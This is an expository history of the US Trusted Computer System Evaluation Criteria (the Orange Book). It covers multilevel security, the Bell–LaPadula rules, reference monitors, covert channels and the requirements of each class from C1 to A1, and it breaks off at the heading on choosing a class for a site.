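# The Orange Book, the Rainbow Series and the evaluation of trusted computer systems

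## What the program evaluated, and the ideas it rested on

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), or Orange Book, were a set of security requirements that the US Defense Department issued in August 1983 and made a departmental standard in December 1985. The National Computer Security Center (NCSC), a unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), used them from 1983 until the late 1990s to rate commercial computer products, mostly operating systems. Ratings ran from D, for products that failed to reach any higher class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class included the requirements of the classes below it. Further booklets in other colours, the Rainbow Series, interpreted and supplemented the criteria.

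The program addressed a security problem that arose with time-sharing. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that earlier computers ran their users' programs one after another, and nobody could interact with a program while it ran. A time-sharing system let many people work at once from separate terminals, so the programs and data of several users sat in main memory together. In a university, the main worry was that one program might overwrite another's memory, and few people minded much if a colleague could read their files. In a military installation, where one user might have a Top Secret clearance and another only a Secret one, the main worry was that users might read data they weren't cleared to see.

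The Defense Department could avoid the problem by never mixing users with different clearances. Stephen Walker described the ways of doing so in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* in 1980. An installation could run the machine at one classification for a while, stop it, clear it and start again at another. It could also run "system high", which meant clearing every user for the most sensitive data on the machine. Some organisations kept duplicate systems, which left them with stale or incomplete data. The department wanted a machine that people with different clearances could use at the same time. That meant relying on the hardware and software to keep them apart, but teams of testers had by then broken into every commercial system they had tried.

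The department also wanted to buy these machines rather than build them. Walker, who ran its computer security work, argued that its operating system needs differed too little from everyone else's to justify the cost of special systems. But the department had been asking manufacturers for "trusted" systems for years without being able to define the term, and manufacturers were reluctant to spend money on a product it might reject.

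The program responded to that impasse. The department published its requirements so that manufacturers could know in advance what each rating required. A manufacturer submitted a product, and a team from the center studied the design documents and source code, tested the working system against each requirement, and wrote a public report with a rating. The center then added the product and its rating to the Evaluated Products List. The Department of Defense (1985) intended the criteria to give buyers a standard for judging products, manufacturers guidance on what to build, and procurement officers requirements they could write into a specification.

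### Levels, labels and clearances

A system with multilevel security holds information of several classifications, serves users who aren't all cleared for all of it, and prevents each user from seeing information they are not authorized to see.

American classification has a ladder of levels: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Beside the ladder stand categories, also called compartments, such as information about nuclear weapons, for which a person needs separate permission. A security level in the TCSEC therefore has two parts, a classification *c* and a set of categories *K*, and the ordering has to respect both:

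(c₁, K₁) ≥ (c₂, K₂) if and only if c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ includes every category in K₂

The first level is then usually said to "dominate" the second. In some pairs, neither level dominates the other. For example, a user with a Secret clearance for compartment B can read Secret, Confidential and Unclassified material in B but nothing in compartment A, even though both compartments use the same classifications.

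A request for classified information has to pass two kinds of access control. Under discretionary access control, users decide who else may open the files they control. This supports the "need-to-know" rule that a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a particular document. Under mandatory access control, the system compares the file's label with the requester's clearance, and no user can override the result.

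Discretionary control is not enough on its own, because a program acts with the permissions of the user who runs it. A Trojan horse is a program that openly does something useful and secretly does something else. If an officer with a Secret clearance runs a text editor that contains a Trojan horse, the editor can copy any file the officer can read, or change the file's permissions so that someone else can read it. A discretionary system would not catch either action.

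### The two Bell–LaPadula rules

The mandatory rules in the TCSEC follow a mathematical model by David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the Mitre Corporation with Air Force funding. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a general description of a computer system with exact notions of "security" and "compromise"; the rule about writing came in their subsequent work. The model deals in subjects and objects. A subject is something active, such as a user or a running program, and an object is something that holds information, such as a file. For a subject *s* and an object *o*:

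- *s* may read *o* only if level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*)

Bell and LaPadula called the first rule the simple security property and the second the \*-property (pronounced "star property"). "No read up" and "no write down" are easier to remember. Here is how they work out for a user with a Secret clearance, running a program at the Secret level, with no categories in play:

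| File | Read? | Write? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Yes: Secret ≥ Confidential | No: Secret is above Confidential |
| Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Top Secret | No: Secret is below Top Secret | Yes: Secret ≤ Top Secret |

The first column of answers is what you would expect with paper documents. The second looks odd, since the user can add to a Top Secret file without being able to read it, and can't write to a Confidential file at all. The write rule is there to stop Trojan horses from leaking information. Suppose a spy with a Confidential clearance has planted one in the editor. The user starts the editor at the Secret level and it opens a Secret file, which the read rule allows. The editor then tries to copy the contents into a Confidential file, where the spy can read them later. Without the write rule, this would succeed without breaking the read rule. The write rule makes the system refuse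 the copy, even if it can't detect that the editor is hostile.

Algebra shows why this works in general. Suppose a program *s* reads file A and writes file B. The read rule gives level(*s*) ≥ level(A), and the write rule gives level(B) ≥ level(*s*), so level(B) ≥ level(A). If a second program copies B into C, the same argument gives level(C) ≥ level(B). However many programs pass the information along, it can only stay at its level or go up, as long as nobody changes the labels.

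Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem, which states that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change of state follows the rules. This was very attractive to evaluators because nobody can list every possible attack, but one can check each of the finite number of operations that change who has access to what.

A person with a Secret clearance can write a Confidential memo by working in a session at the Confidential level. The clearance sets the maximum level for the programs that act for that person, and they can run at a lower one. During the session, the user can't access Secret files.

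The rules have a large gap, though, because they control where information flows without limiting the damage that lower-level programs can do. Under the two inequalities alone, a Confidential program may overwrite a Top Secret file. This fits an institution whose main fear is disclosure. The National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), an appendix to a longer study of computer security, reported that many commercial users found the emphasis on disclosure excessive. It also faulted the criteria for giving too little attention to data integrity.

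### The part of the system that enforces the rules

The TCSEC took its model for enforcing access rules, the reference monitor, from a 1972 report for the Air Force by a panel under the consultant James Anderson. A reference monitor is an abstract mechanism that checks every access by a subject to an object. A real mechanism has to meet three conditions to qualify as one: nobody can tamper with it, no access can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

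A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. The designer moves all security decisions from the operating system into a primitive core that runs directly on the hardware. Everything else, including the rest of the operating system, must request access through the kernel. If the kernel is correct, a bug elsewhere may crash a program or lose data, but it can't expose a Secret file to an unauthorized person. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, an early demonstration kernel written by Mitre had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, though later kernels were much more complex.

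Most commercial operating systems had no such core, and the Department of Defense wanted to rate those too. It therefore used a broader term, the trusted computing base (TCB), for every part of a system on which the enforcement of its security policy depends. In a system with a kernel, the TCB can be fairly small. In an ordinary operating system to which the manufacturer later added security controls, the TCB may be the whole operating system, which does not meet the third condition. The department accepted this for the lower classes. It recognized that testing was the best evidence available for such systems, but that no test of something so complex could be exhaustive and a later attack might always succeed.

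Even a well-designed kernel can't provide security alone, because some ordinary jobs break the write rule. A print spooler, for example, collects files for printing and places them in a queue for the right printer. To handle Top Secret documents, it has to run at Top Secret. But then it can't place a Confidential document in the queue for a Confidential printer, since that would be writing to a lower level. The manufacturer could provide a separate printing path for every level, which is expensive, or exempt the spooler from the write rule.

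Designers generally chose the exemption. They called such a program a trusted subject, meaning that it may write down but is trusted not to mix information of different levels. Backup programs and network interfaces raise the same difficulty. The guarantee from the algebra above still holds for untrusted programs but doesn't cover exempt ones, so somebody has to show by other means that an exempt program behaves correctly, even when a hostile user is feeding it input. Trusted subjects therefore belong to the TCB, and an evaluator has to examine them along with the kernel. Confidence in them depends on the quality of that examination.

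### Leaks that break neither rule

A covert channel is a way of passing information, in violation of the security policy, through a mechanism that nobody meant to carry it. File locks give a simple example. Most systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, because the reader might otherwise get a half-changed version. Suppose that a Top Secret program may read an Unclassified file but not write to it, while a program with no clearance may do both.

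The Top Secret program sends a 1 by opening the file for reading, which locks it, so the system refuses the uncleared program's request to write. It sends a 0 by leaving the file closed, so the request succeeds. By repeating this, the programs can leak a Top Secret document one bit at a time. Both follow the rules, which allow a Top Secret program to read an Unclassified file and an Unclassified program to write to one. The information passes through the state of the lock, which the designers didn't think of as an object and didn't label.

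In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson published the trick in a civilian setting, where a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and doesn't want it to report back to the program's owner. The two communicating programs need to know when one bit ends and the next begins, so his version uses three files. One carries the bit, and the other two serve as signals for "sent" and "received", which the programs raise and lower in turn.

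Lampson had a remedy for this case. When a program tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the reader a private copy and let the writer carry on, so that the writer learns nothing. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way of identifying every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Some of them don't involve storage at all. A program can signal by keeping the processor busy until an agreed time, and another program can read the signal off the clock when it finally gets its turn. (Lampson kept the word "covert" for effects of this second kind and counted the file lock as a storage channel; the TCSEC called both covert, and distinguished covert storage channels from covert timing channels.)

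Removing covert channels often slows the machine for everybody, because they arise from the sharing that the system is built to provide. For the higher classes, the criteria therefore required developers to search for these channels and estimate how fast each could leak information, and gave guidance on what rates were tolerable.

### What a rating covered

The TCSEC set requirements for security features and for assurance. A security feature is something the system does, such as asking for a password, labeling a file or keeping an audit log. Assurance is the grounds for believing that the features work as the manufacturer claims. It comes from testing, a clean design, documents that an outsider can check and, at the top of the scale, formal proof. Class A1 required the same security features as class B3, but the maker of an A1 product had to give much stronger reasons to believe that they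 worked correctly.

Walker argued that failing to find flaws by attacking a system can't establish that it has none. Testers' long record of breaking into systems supported his point. The criteria therefore required evidence about how the manufacturer had designed and built the system, as well as evidence from trying to break it, and the higher classes required more evidence about design and construction.

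A rating was also a judgement about a product and not about any place where people used it. The Department of Defense separated the center's evaluation from two further steps. Certification was a technical examination of a particular system against the security requirements for its intended use. Accreditation was the official permission to run that system with sensitive information, and it rested with a "designated approving authority" in the organisation concerned. The center's report fed into both steps and replaced neither. It left out the sensitivity of the data, the clearances of the actual users, the locks on the doors, the communications lines and the stray electronic signals that equipment gives off. (Certification and accreditation have since given way to the Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to a later note in Cryptosmith's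 *MLS Introduction* (2005).)

The same product could thus be acceptable at one site and unacceptable at another. A C2 system, which has no mandatory controls, might be adequate in an office where everyone was cleared for everything on the machine. If the office then connected a few terminals for people without that clearance, the approving authority would have good reason to refuse the system, even though the product and its rating had not changed.

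## From the Ware report to a Defense Department standard, 1967–1985

In 1967 a large defense contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it also used for a classified aircraft project. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the Defense Department then realized that it had no policy for such a case. That October the Defense Science Board, which advises the department on technical matters, set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to find ways of protecting classified information on shared computers.

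The task force presented its conclusions in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), better known as the Ware report. Its hardest case was the "open" system, where some users have no clearance. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, identifies two findings as especially influential: the technology of the late 1960s could not provide a secure open system, and ordinary commercial software would lack the necessary controls because its designers hadn't built them in. The department classified the report Confidential, so few people outside national security read it. The Ware report acknowledged that its contents could all be found in a well-stocked technical library, but predicted that readers would take it for official policy.

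The findings were bad news for the Air Force. Its Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service and wanted to handle its occasional classified missions on mainframes that uncleared people also used. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon had a milder problem: programmers with Secret clearances built models that analysts then ran on Top Secret data. Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a new doctorate from MIT, complained that Ware's panel had listed the problems and offered "almost nothing by way of solutions".

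### A plan to build secure systems

Schell commissioned a second panel, partly because his commanding officer wanted expert support for the work. It met six times between February and September 1972, and its report appeared under James Anderson's name. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the reference monitor described above and a research program to build systems around it. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it had no secure multilevel systems, and that the research would cost $8 million, not including the systems themselves.

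The research was supposed to produce procurement specifications. The government would then ask for proposals, and capable suppliers would build what it wanted. Lipner, who served on the panel, finds it surprising that its report leaves out the commercial computer industry. That industry sold to a broad market and treated government requirements as only one consideration among several.

Schell's best candidate for a secure system was Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had helped develop with security as a design goal and that Honeywell sold. The Data Services Center bought a version that enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules but had no security kernel. Project Guardian was meant to supply one. Honeywell's *Project Guardian Prototype Secure Multics Specification* (1976) gave the goal as a certified, secure, multilevel Multics. Honeywell would also build a minicomputer called the Secure Communications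 Processor (SCOMP), with its own kernel, to handle traffic between the mainframe and its terminals. The Air Force, Honeywell and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the work.

The funding collapsed in 1976, while the redesign of Multics was still at an early stage. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters had never fully backed the project. Another reason, MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest, is that Schell's superiors may not have wanted one service to pay for solving a problem that the whole department had.

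Stephen Walker, who managed computer security research at ARPA, kept the work going. By the late 1970s ARPA was paying for all or part of at least four systems:

- KVM, in which the System Development Corporation added a kernel to IBM's VM/370, a program that divides one mainframe into several virtual machines.
- KSOS, a version of Unix with a kernel, by Ford Aerospace.
- SCOMP, which Honeywell turned from a communications processor into the base for an operating system similar to Unix. (It later became the first product to earn an A1 rating.)
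- Data Secure Unix at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which had a kernel but did not aim at multilevel security.

These systems, except perhaps the one at UCLA, were meant for practical use. But government research contractors were building them, and even Honeywell gave the job to its government contracting arm. Nobody had yet worked out how to get the results into the products that manufacturers sold to everyone else.

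### From commissioning systems to judging them

Walker moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and launched the Computer Security Initiative to set up the evaluation of commercial products described above. This reversed the Anderson panel's plan, in which the government would specify the system and pay for it.

The origin of the idea is unclear. Lipner found no mention of the change in Walker's oral history. Sheila Brand, later the Orange Book's main author, traced it to a 1977 workshop on computer security auditing that Walker attended, but the workshop's report does not explicitly call for evaluating commercial products.

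It is harder to establish when Walker changed his mind than why. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that he wanted to avoid the way the NSA bought encryption equipment, where it gave a contractor's staff security clearances and dictated every detail. He wanted manufacturers to build security into their normal products and sell them to anyone. The department also had a practical problem with special-purpose systems. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that they became fragile as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the developers who understood the software moved on.

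Market pressure alone had not produced secure products. Schaefer worked at the System Development Corporation, which sold penetration tests in the hope that shocked clients would pay to have their systems rebuilt. But proper repairs cost too much for any single client, and manufacturers saw little demand from other customers. Most clients settled for patches, which tended to introduce new holes. A published standard could help by letting many buyers ask for the same thing. Manufacturers disliked the idea of evaluation less than building to a government specification, and many joined informal technical exchanges with the department's experts.

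### Two early scales

The Initiative now needed a way to measure security. In November 1978 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, held a workshop in Miami Beach, where a panel led by Theodore Lee and including Walker took up the question. The bureau published the panel's report in *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security II*. The panel drew concentric circles and divided them into eight sectors. Four covered assurance: hardware, software, development and testing, and operation and maintenance. The other four covered protection: prevention, detection, how finely the system could grant access, and the interface for setting policy.

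The center of the diagram stood for no confidence, and a system earned more confidence in a sector as it met requirements further out. In the software sector, for instance, the steps ran from a formal design specification to a verified implementation. The panel did not say how steps in different sectors compared, and it proposed no method of evaluation. A buyer could see where a product was strong or weak but could not rank two products with different strengths.

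Walker asked Mitre to develop the scheme further. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) replaced the sectors with seven ordered levels, each of which included the requirements of the one below. Teams of experts tested the levels on real products under nondisclosure agreements. Tymshare's Gnosis fit the levels poorly. It controlled access with unforgeable tokens, so any program holding a file's token could use the file, and the team struggled to explain how such a system could hold individual users accountable.

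The department founded its evaluation center at the NSA in 1981, with Schell as deputy director, and the staff turned Nibaldi's levels into draft criteria. After some argument over whether buyers should pick requirements from a menu, they kept a single ordered scale. Dan Edwards of the center modeled the labels on bond ratings. Letters marked the divisions, and the numbers within a division rose with strength so that nobody could later add a weaker class below C1 or B1.

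The table compares Nibaldi's levels with the classes in the May 1982 draft. The pairing is approximate because the two schemes set their boundaries differently. The examples are the ones Schaefer gives from the draft.

| Nibaldi's level, 1979 | Nearest class, May 1982 | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No protection | D: Minimal protection | None |
| 1: Limited controlled sharing | C1: Discretionary security protection | Unix |
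| 1: Limited controlled sharing | C2: Controlled access protection | RACF, ACF2 and other security add-ons for IBM's MVS |
| 2: Extensive mandatory security | B1: Labeled security protection | Honeywell's GCOS, with security added later |
| 3: Structured protection mechanism | B2: Structured protection | Commercial Multics |
| No close equivalent | B3: Security domains | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced |
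| 4: Design correspondence | A1: Verified design | KVM, KSOS, SCOMP and SACDIN, an Air Force communications system |
| 5: Implementation correspondence | A2: Verified implementation | None |
| 6: Object code analysis | No equivalent | None |

The biggest change was near the bottom of the scale. Nibaldi had required extensive mandatory controls from level 2 upwards, which left only one level for products without them. Most commercial systems had no such controls, so the center made two classes for them. It expected manufacturers to enter at C2 and work their way up as the market grew, which depended on demand that nobody had yet seen. B1, which the staff called "training wheels", was meant to be the easy introduction to mandatory controls.

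### What changed between the drafts

The center presented the first draft, 43 pages in a powder-blue cover, in May 1982. Schaefer, who had arrived the month before as chief scientist, says that the drafters thought they had it nearly right and planned to publish the final version in October, but they received enough comments to fill file drawers. Further drafts followed in November and January. The criteria were published on 15 August 1983, in an orange cover, and ran to 117 pages.

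Some changes made the criteria easier to use. Buyers asked for the complete requirements of each class in one place, so they could copy them into a purchase specification. Brand, who ran the revision, also replaced the mathematical language of "dominance" with explicit rules for reading and writing. But the writing group included no specialist in contract law, and Schaefer admits it didn't think to ask experienced procurement officers to check the wording.

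Class A2 remained until January 1983. It would have required formal proof that the source code matched the verified design, and development by a team with security clearances. The Orange Book dropped it because nobody could yet do this for a real product, and the class would have had to be redefined if the technology ever caught up. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate, based on one of the few projects to finish such a proof, that a highly trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take one person between 1,700 and 5,000 working days. The UCLA team had stopped after verifying 35 to 40 percent of its kernel. A speculative page headed "Beyond Class (A1)" replaced A2.

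By contrast, a change to B1 made the class stricter. Nibaldi's level 2 had included controls on the flow of information, but the May 1982 draft required labels at B1 without the rule against writing down, which protects against Trojan horses. The final version restored the rule. Lipner reports that nobody seems to have recorded the reason at the time, but that the authors wanted programmers to be able to write an application once and run it on any system with labels. They assumed that mandatory controls would soon be everywhere.

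The Orange Book also omitted the first draft's example systems. Schell had suggested them to keep the group focused on what engineers could build, though the B3 example was an unfinished system. Without the examples, evaluators had only the text to work from, and manufacturers who remembered the first draft had expectations that the text didn't support.

IBM was the first to find this out. The draft had named RACF as a C2 product, but in 1984 it received a C1. As Lipner remembers it, the rating was lower because RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones, though he notes that the available documents give no reason. Schaefer instead blames the option to switch off auditing, which IBM's customers wanted for better performance. The kernel of KVM, an example for A1, could not distinguish between users sharing a virtual machine, so it could not control access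 by individuals, which even C1 required. Schaefer concludes that KVM would have received a D, despite its design.

These mismatches are the best argument for keeping the examples. The examples would not have settled whether the requirement or the authors' judgement of the product was wrong, but somebody would have had to choose before publication. Instead, the question came up during evaluations, when manufacturers had already spent their money.

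### Two years of negotiation

The center published the Orange Book in 1983 as its own document, not as a department standard. To give its ratings official standing in purchasing and accreditation, the center needed the whole department to adopt the criteria as a standard, so it had to persuade the armed services and the defense agencies to support them.

Schaefer calls their objections a near tidal wave. Some agencies feared that a standard would stifle research, and others that it would not suit computers built into weapons and other equipment. Parts of the intelligence community said the criteria did not support their elaborate markings for who may receive a document, and one agency insisted on a new class, C3, for its own needs. More than one agency wanted the standard to be optional, since nobody had "validated" a threat to computer security and the defenses were expensive. Officials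 also asked why the center demanded so much work on covert channels but had no explicit requirement against attacks that put a system out of service.

Meanwhile, the first evaluations exposed faults in the text. A requirement at C2, for example, allowed the trusted computing base to control only "a defined subset" of the system's subjects and objects. It did not specify whether a program outside the subset could use a file inside it, or whether the system had to audit the attempt. Evaluators and manufacturers wrote long papers on such points, and decisions could take months.

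The center's managers nevertheless decided not to correct the text to reflect what the staff were learning, because the services and agencies were slowly agreeing to the existing wording and any change might have reopened the argument. Schaefer and his colleagues therefore spent the negotiations defending criteria they knew were flawed, which he describes as a "bitter pill". Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, signed the standard on 26 December 1985.

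Another flaw came to light only some years later. Class B3 required that a file's owner be able to list both the people and groups allowed access to it and those denied access. The Orange Book did not specify what should happen when a user was on the first list and the user's group was on the second. As far as Schaefer knows, nobody ever resolved the question satisfactorily.

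## What each class required, and how a class was matched to a risk

The 1985 standard grouped the requirements for each class under four headings. Security policy covered the access rules, and accountability covered identifying users and recording what they did. Assurance covered the design, testing and upkeep of the trusted computing base (TCB). Documentation covered the manuals and design papers that the manufacturer had to hand over. The Department of Defense used capital letters for whatever was new in a class. An appendix traced 27 requirements from C1 to A1, so a manufacturer with a C2 product could see what it would have to add for B1.

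The table shows how many of the 27 requirements were new in each class or differed from those in the class below.

| Class | New or changed | Main additions | What they guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 9 | Login, file permissions, basic tests and manuals | Accidents among colleagues |
| C2 | 7 | Individual identities, audit trail, clearing of reused storage | Untraceable misuse, leftover data |
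| B1 | 14 | Labels, mandatory access control, examination of source code | Trojan horses that copy data to a lower level |
| B2 | 15 | Modular TCB, formal policy model, search for covert storage channels, trusted path | Covert leaks, fake login screens, flaws in a tangled design |
| B3 | 11 | Minimal TCB, alarms, safe recovery, search for timing channels | Flaws that survive in a large TCB, attacks in progress, crashes |
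| A1 | 7 | Formal specification and proof of the design, trusted distribution | Design errors that testing misses, tampering before delivery |

The counts are only a rough guide to effort, because writing a formal specification for A1 is far more work than adding a field to the audit record for B1. By count, B1 and B2 are the largest steps, and 25 of the 27 requirements apply in some form by B2.

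### C1 and C2: users who control their own files

Class D had no requirements. Class C1 was for people who work together on data of the same sensitivity and mainly need protection from each other's mistakes. Users had to log in, usually with a password, before doing anything else. They could then choose which named people or groups had access to their files. The TCB had to protect itself from interference, such as a user's program trying to alter its code. Testers checked that the security mechanisms worked as the manuals described and that there was no obvious way around them. The manufacturer supplied a guide for users, a manual for the administrator, the test plan with its results, and a description of its "philosophy of protection" and how the TCB implemented it.

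C2 made it possible to trace an action to one person. Each user needed a unique identity, and the TCB had to be able to record logins, file openings, program starts, deletions and the actions of operators and administrators. Each record gave the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. The administrator had to be able to pick out one person's actions, and the manual had to explain how to examine and maintain the audit files. Users could now also grant or refuse access to one individual.

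C2 also added a requirement called object reuse. When a user deletes a file, many systems only mark its space as free, so the next user given that space can read the old data. C2 required the TCB to make that data unavailable, even in encrypted form. Testers also had to look for obvious flaws that would let a user get at other people's resources, the passwords or the audit trail.

A C2 product, like any purely discretionary system, offered no defense against a Trojan horse. The audit trail would record only that an authorized user had opened the file.

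### B1: labels that users cannot override

A C2 system had no record of how sensitive a file was. At B1 the TCB had to keep a label for every subject and storage object under its control and apply the two Bell–LaPadula rules to them. It also had to store each user's clearance with the login data, so that nobody could start a program at a level above their clearance.

Six of the eight entirely new requirements at B1 concerned the labels themselves. The rules are useless if a label is wrong or gets separated from its data, which is most likely to happen when data enters or leaves the machine. If someone loaded unlabeled data, the TCB had to get its level from an authorized user. The TCB had to treat each device and communication line as single-level or multilevel, and that setting could be changed only by hand. When the TCB wrote a file to a multilevel device, it had to store the file's label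 on the same physical medium. By default, it had to mark printed pages at the top and bottom, and it had to be able to record any override of the marking in the audit trail.

A system needed only two levels to meet the requirement, but the department suggested at least 16 classifications and 64 categories so that programs could move between systems.

Testing also changed at B1. A team that thoroughly understood the product had to study its design documents, source code and object code. They looked for any flaw that would let a program read, change or delete data against the rules, and the manufacturer had to remove or neutralize each one they found. They also tried to make the TCB stop responding to other users, so the complaint described above, that the criteria ignored attacks that put a system out of service, does not fully apply to B1. The manufacturer also had to maintain a model of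 the product's security policy, which could be informal, and explain why the model was sufficient.

Two important gaps remained. The TCB could still control only "a defined subset" of the subjects and objects, the phrase that caused much argument at C2. Nobody had to search for covert channels, so a Trojan horse might still leak a file's contents through one, such as a lock.

### B2: a system that somebody can analyse

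A manufacturer could reach B1 by adding labels to an existing operating system, but B2 generally meant changing how the system was built. B2 required the TCB to consist of well-defined, largely independent modules. The designers had to separate the parts that were critical to protection from the rest, using the hardware where they could, and give each module only the privileges it needed, to limit the damage if it contained an error. Mandatory control now had to cover every resource that a program outside the TCB could reach, directly or indirectly, rather than a "defined subset".

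The manufacturer had to supply a formal model of the security policy and a proof that the model was consistent with its axioms. It also had to write a descriptive top-level specification, in English or a design notation, of what each function of the TCB does and what exceptions and error messages it can produce. Testers then checked the system against this specification. Error messages matter because they can carry information, as in the file-lock channel, where the refusal to write is the signal.

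B2 was the lowest class to address covert channels. The developer had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum speed of each. The TCB had to be able to audit events that a program might use to exploit them. The design documents had to give the speed of any known storage channel whose use auditing could not detect.

Other additions dealt with more ordinary attacks and errors:

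- A hostile program can imitate the login screen and collect passwords. B2 required a trusted path, which is a direct connection to the TCB that only the user can start, such as a reserved key that no other program can intercept.
- Users can lose track of the level at which they are working. The TCB had to notify them immediately whenever it changed, and tell them the current level if they asked.
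- A terminal may stand in an unguarded room. The TCB had to support a minimum and maximum level for each device, so that an administrator could keep Top Secret data off that terminal.
- A later change can reintroduce a flaw. The manufacturer had to control all changes to the specifications, code and documents, and have tools for comparing each new version with the last to confirm that it contained only the intended changes.

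B2 also separated operators' functions from administrators', so someone who only changed tapes did not need the power to change clearances. The National Research Council, in *Computers at Risk* (1991), nevertheless considered the criteria weak on separation of duty. They required none below B2, so a C2 product might provide none.

For a B2 rating, testers had to judge the system "relatively resistant to penetration". The manufacturer had to correct every flaw they found and could no longer just neutralize it.

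### B3 and A1: the same features, with better evidence

B3 was the first class that required all three properties of a reference monitor, including a TCB small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The designers had to build the TCB around a single protection mechanism that was complete and conceptually simple, and leave out any module that was not needed for protection. The manufacturer had to give a convincing argument that the specification agreed with the formal model, and show informally that the code agreed with the specification. To pass testing, a system could have no design flaws and at most a few correctable coding errors among the problems found, and the testers needed reasonable confidence that few errors remained.

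B3 also required the TCB to watch for patterns of events that suggested an attack, alert the security administrator when they passed a threshold, and end the activity in the least disruptive way if it continued. Administrators had to take a separate, recorded step before they could use their security powers. After a crash, the system had to recover without weakening its protection, so a file could not, for example, come back without its label. The search for covert channels now included timing channels. Users could reach the trusted path whenever they needed it, for example to change security level. The lists of excluded users and groups, whose ambiguity nobody resolved, were also new at B3.

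A1 kept the features of B3, so all seven of its new or changed requirements were for assurance or documentation. The department had good reason to stop adding features, because it held that confidence in a TCB falls as its code grows. The remaining risk at B3 was a design error that neither the informal arguments nor the tests had revealed, and another feature would not have reduced that risk.

A1 instead required the manufacturer to connect the policy to the running system through a series of documents:

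1. A formal model stated the policy, with a mathematical proof that the model was consistent and sufficient to support it.
2. A formal top-level specification described the design in a mathematical language. The manufacturer had to show that it agreed with the model, using formal techniques where tools existed and informal ones elsewhere.
3. An informal mapping connected the specification to the source code, and the testers could use it to plan their attacks.

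The proof therefore covered the design but not the code, which is why the class was called "Verified Design". The informal mapping and the tests were the defenses against a programmer's mistakes in implementing the design. Developers also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels, although informal methods were acceptable for finding timing channels. They had to justify any channel they left open.

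The only wholly new requirement at A1 was trusted distribution. An attacker who can't break a verified kernel may be able to replace it on the way to the customer, so customers needed procedures for checking that what arrived matched the master copy exactly. The manufacturer also had to guard the master copy and control changes to hardware and firmware as well as software throughout the product's life.

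### Beyond A1

The department generally did not expect to add more classes to the scale, except in division A. The page on systems "Beyond Class (A1)" described research directions that might eventually become requirements, and described most of them as beyond the technology of the time.

The main goal, as with the abandoned class A2, was formal proof down to the source code. The Department of Defense said experience had shown that such proofs succeeded only when the most detailed specification closely matched the code. Developers would therefore need to use a programming language with a complete formal definition and work from the abstract design down to the code in careful stages.

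Even if the source code were proved correct, a compiler could introduce an error while translating it, or faulty hardware could run it incorrectly. The page therefore extended the concern for correctness to compilers, assemblers, loaders, hardware and firmware. It also proposed generating some tests automatically from the formal specifications, demonstrating that the TCB protected itself and checked every access, and treating timing channels more fully. To guard against a developer deliberately planting a flaw, only people with clearances would design the TCB, in a trusted facility.

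### How fast a leak, and how much testing

The standard included numerical guidance on covert channels, separate from its requirements. The department considered a channel too fast if it could carry more than 100 bits per second. Many terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as quickly as an ordinary device could display it. The department accepted channels with a maximum rate below 1 bit per second in most settings, because they often lay deep in the design and were expensive to slow down.

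For channels that fell between those limits and were impractical to close, the department recommended auditing, so that an administrator could detect and deal with a serious leak. It wanted the TCB to be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 16,000 bits. A program could leak it in under three minutes at 100 bits per second, in about four and a half hours at 1 bit per second, and in about 44 hours at one bit every ten seconds. These limits therefore make a real difference for long documents but not for short secrets. The US government's encryption standard at the time used 56-bit keys, and a channel of 1 bit per second could leak one in less than a minute.

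The standard also described the teams that the center would use for security testing. All degrees were in computer science or the equivalent.

| | Division C | Division B | Division A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum team | 2 with bachelor's degrees | 2 with bachelor's degrees, 1 with a master's | 1 with a bachelor's degree, 2 with master's |
| Members with experience of a previous security test | None required | 1 | 2 |
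| Tests of the team's own design | At least 5 | At least 15 | At least 25 |
| Elapsed time | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Minimum hands-on time | 20 hours in total | 30 hours per member | 50 hours per member |

Each team also reran the manufacturer's tests. It designed its own tests using the "flaw hypothesis" method or a similar one. The members studied the specifications and documents, listed flaws the system might have, and ranked them by likelihood, ease of exploitation and how much control they would give an attacker. They used the ranked list to direct their tests. In division A, one member had to know the hardware well enough to understand its diagnostic programs, and one had to have shown programming skill on the system equivalent to adding a device driver.

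These are modest amounts of testing. The smallest team in division A had to do only 150 hours of hands-on testing in total, which is less than four weeks of work for one person. The guidance also set the same minimum for all of division B, even though finding one design flaw was enough to fail a B3 product but not a B1 product.

### Choosing a class for a particular site

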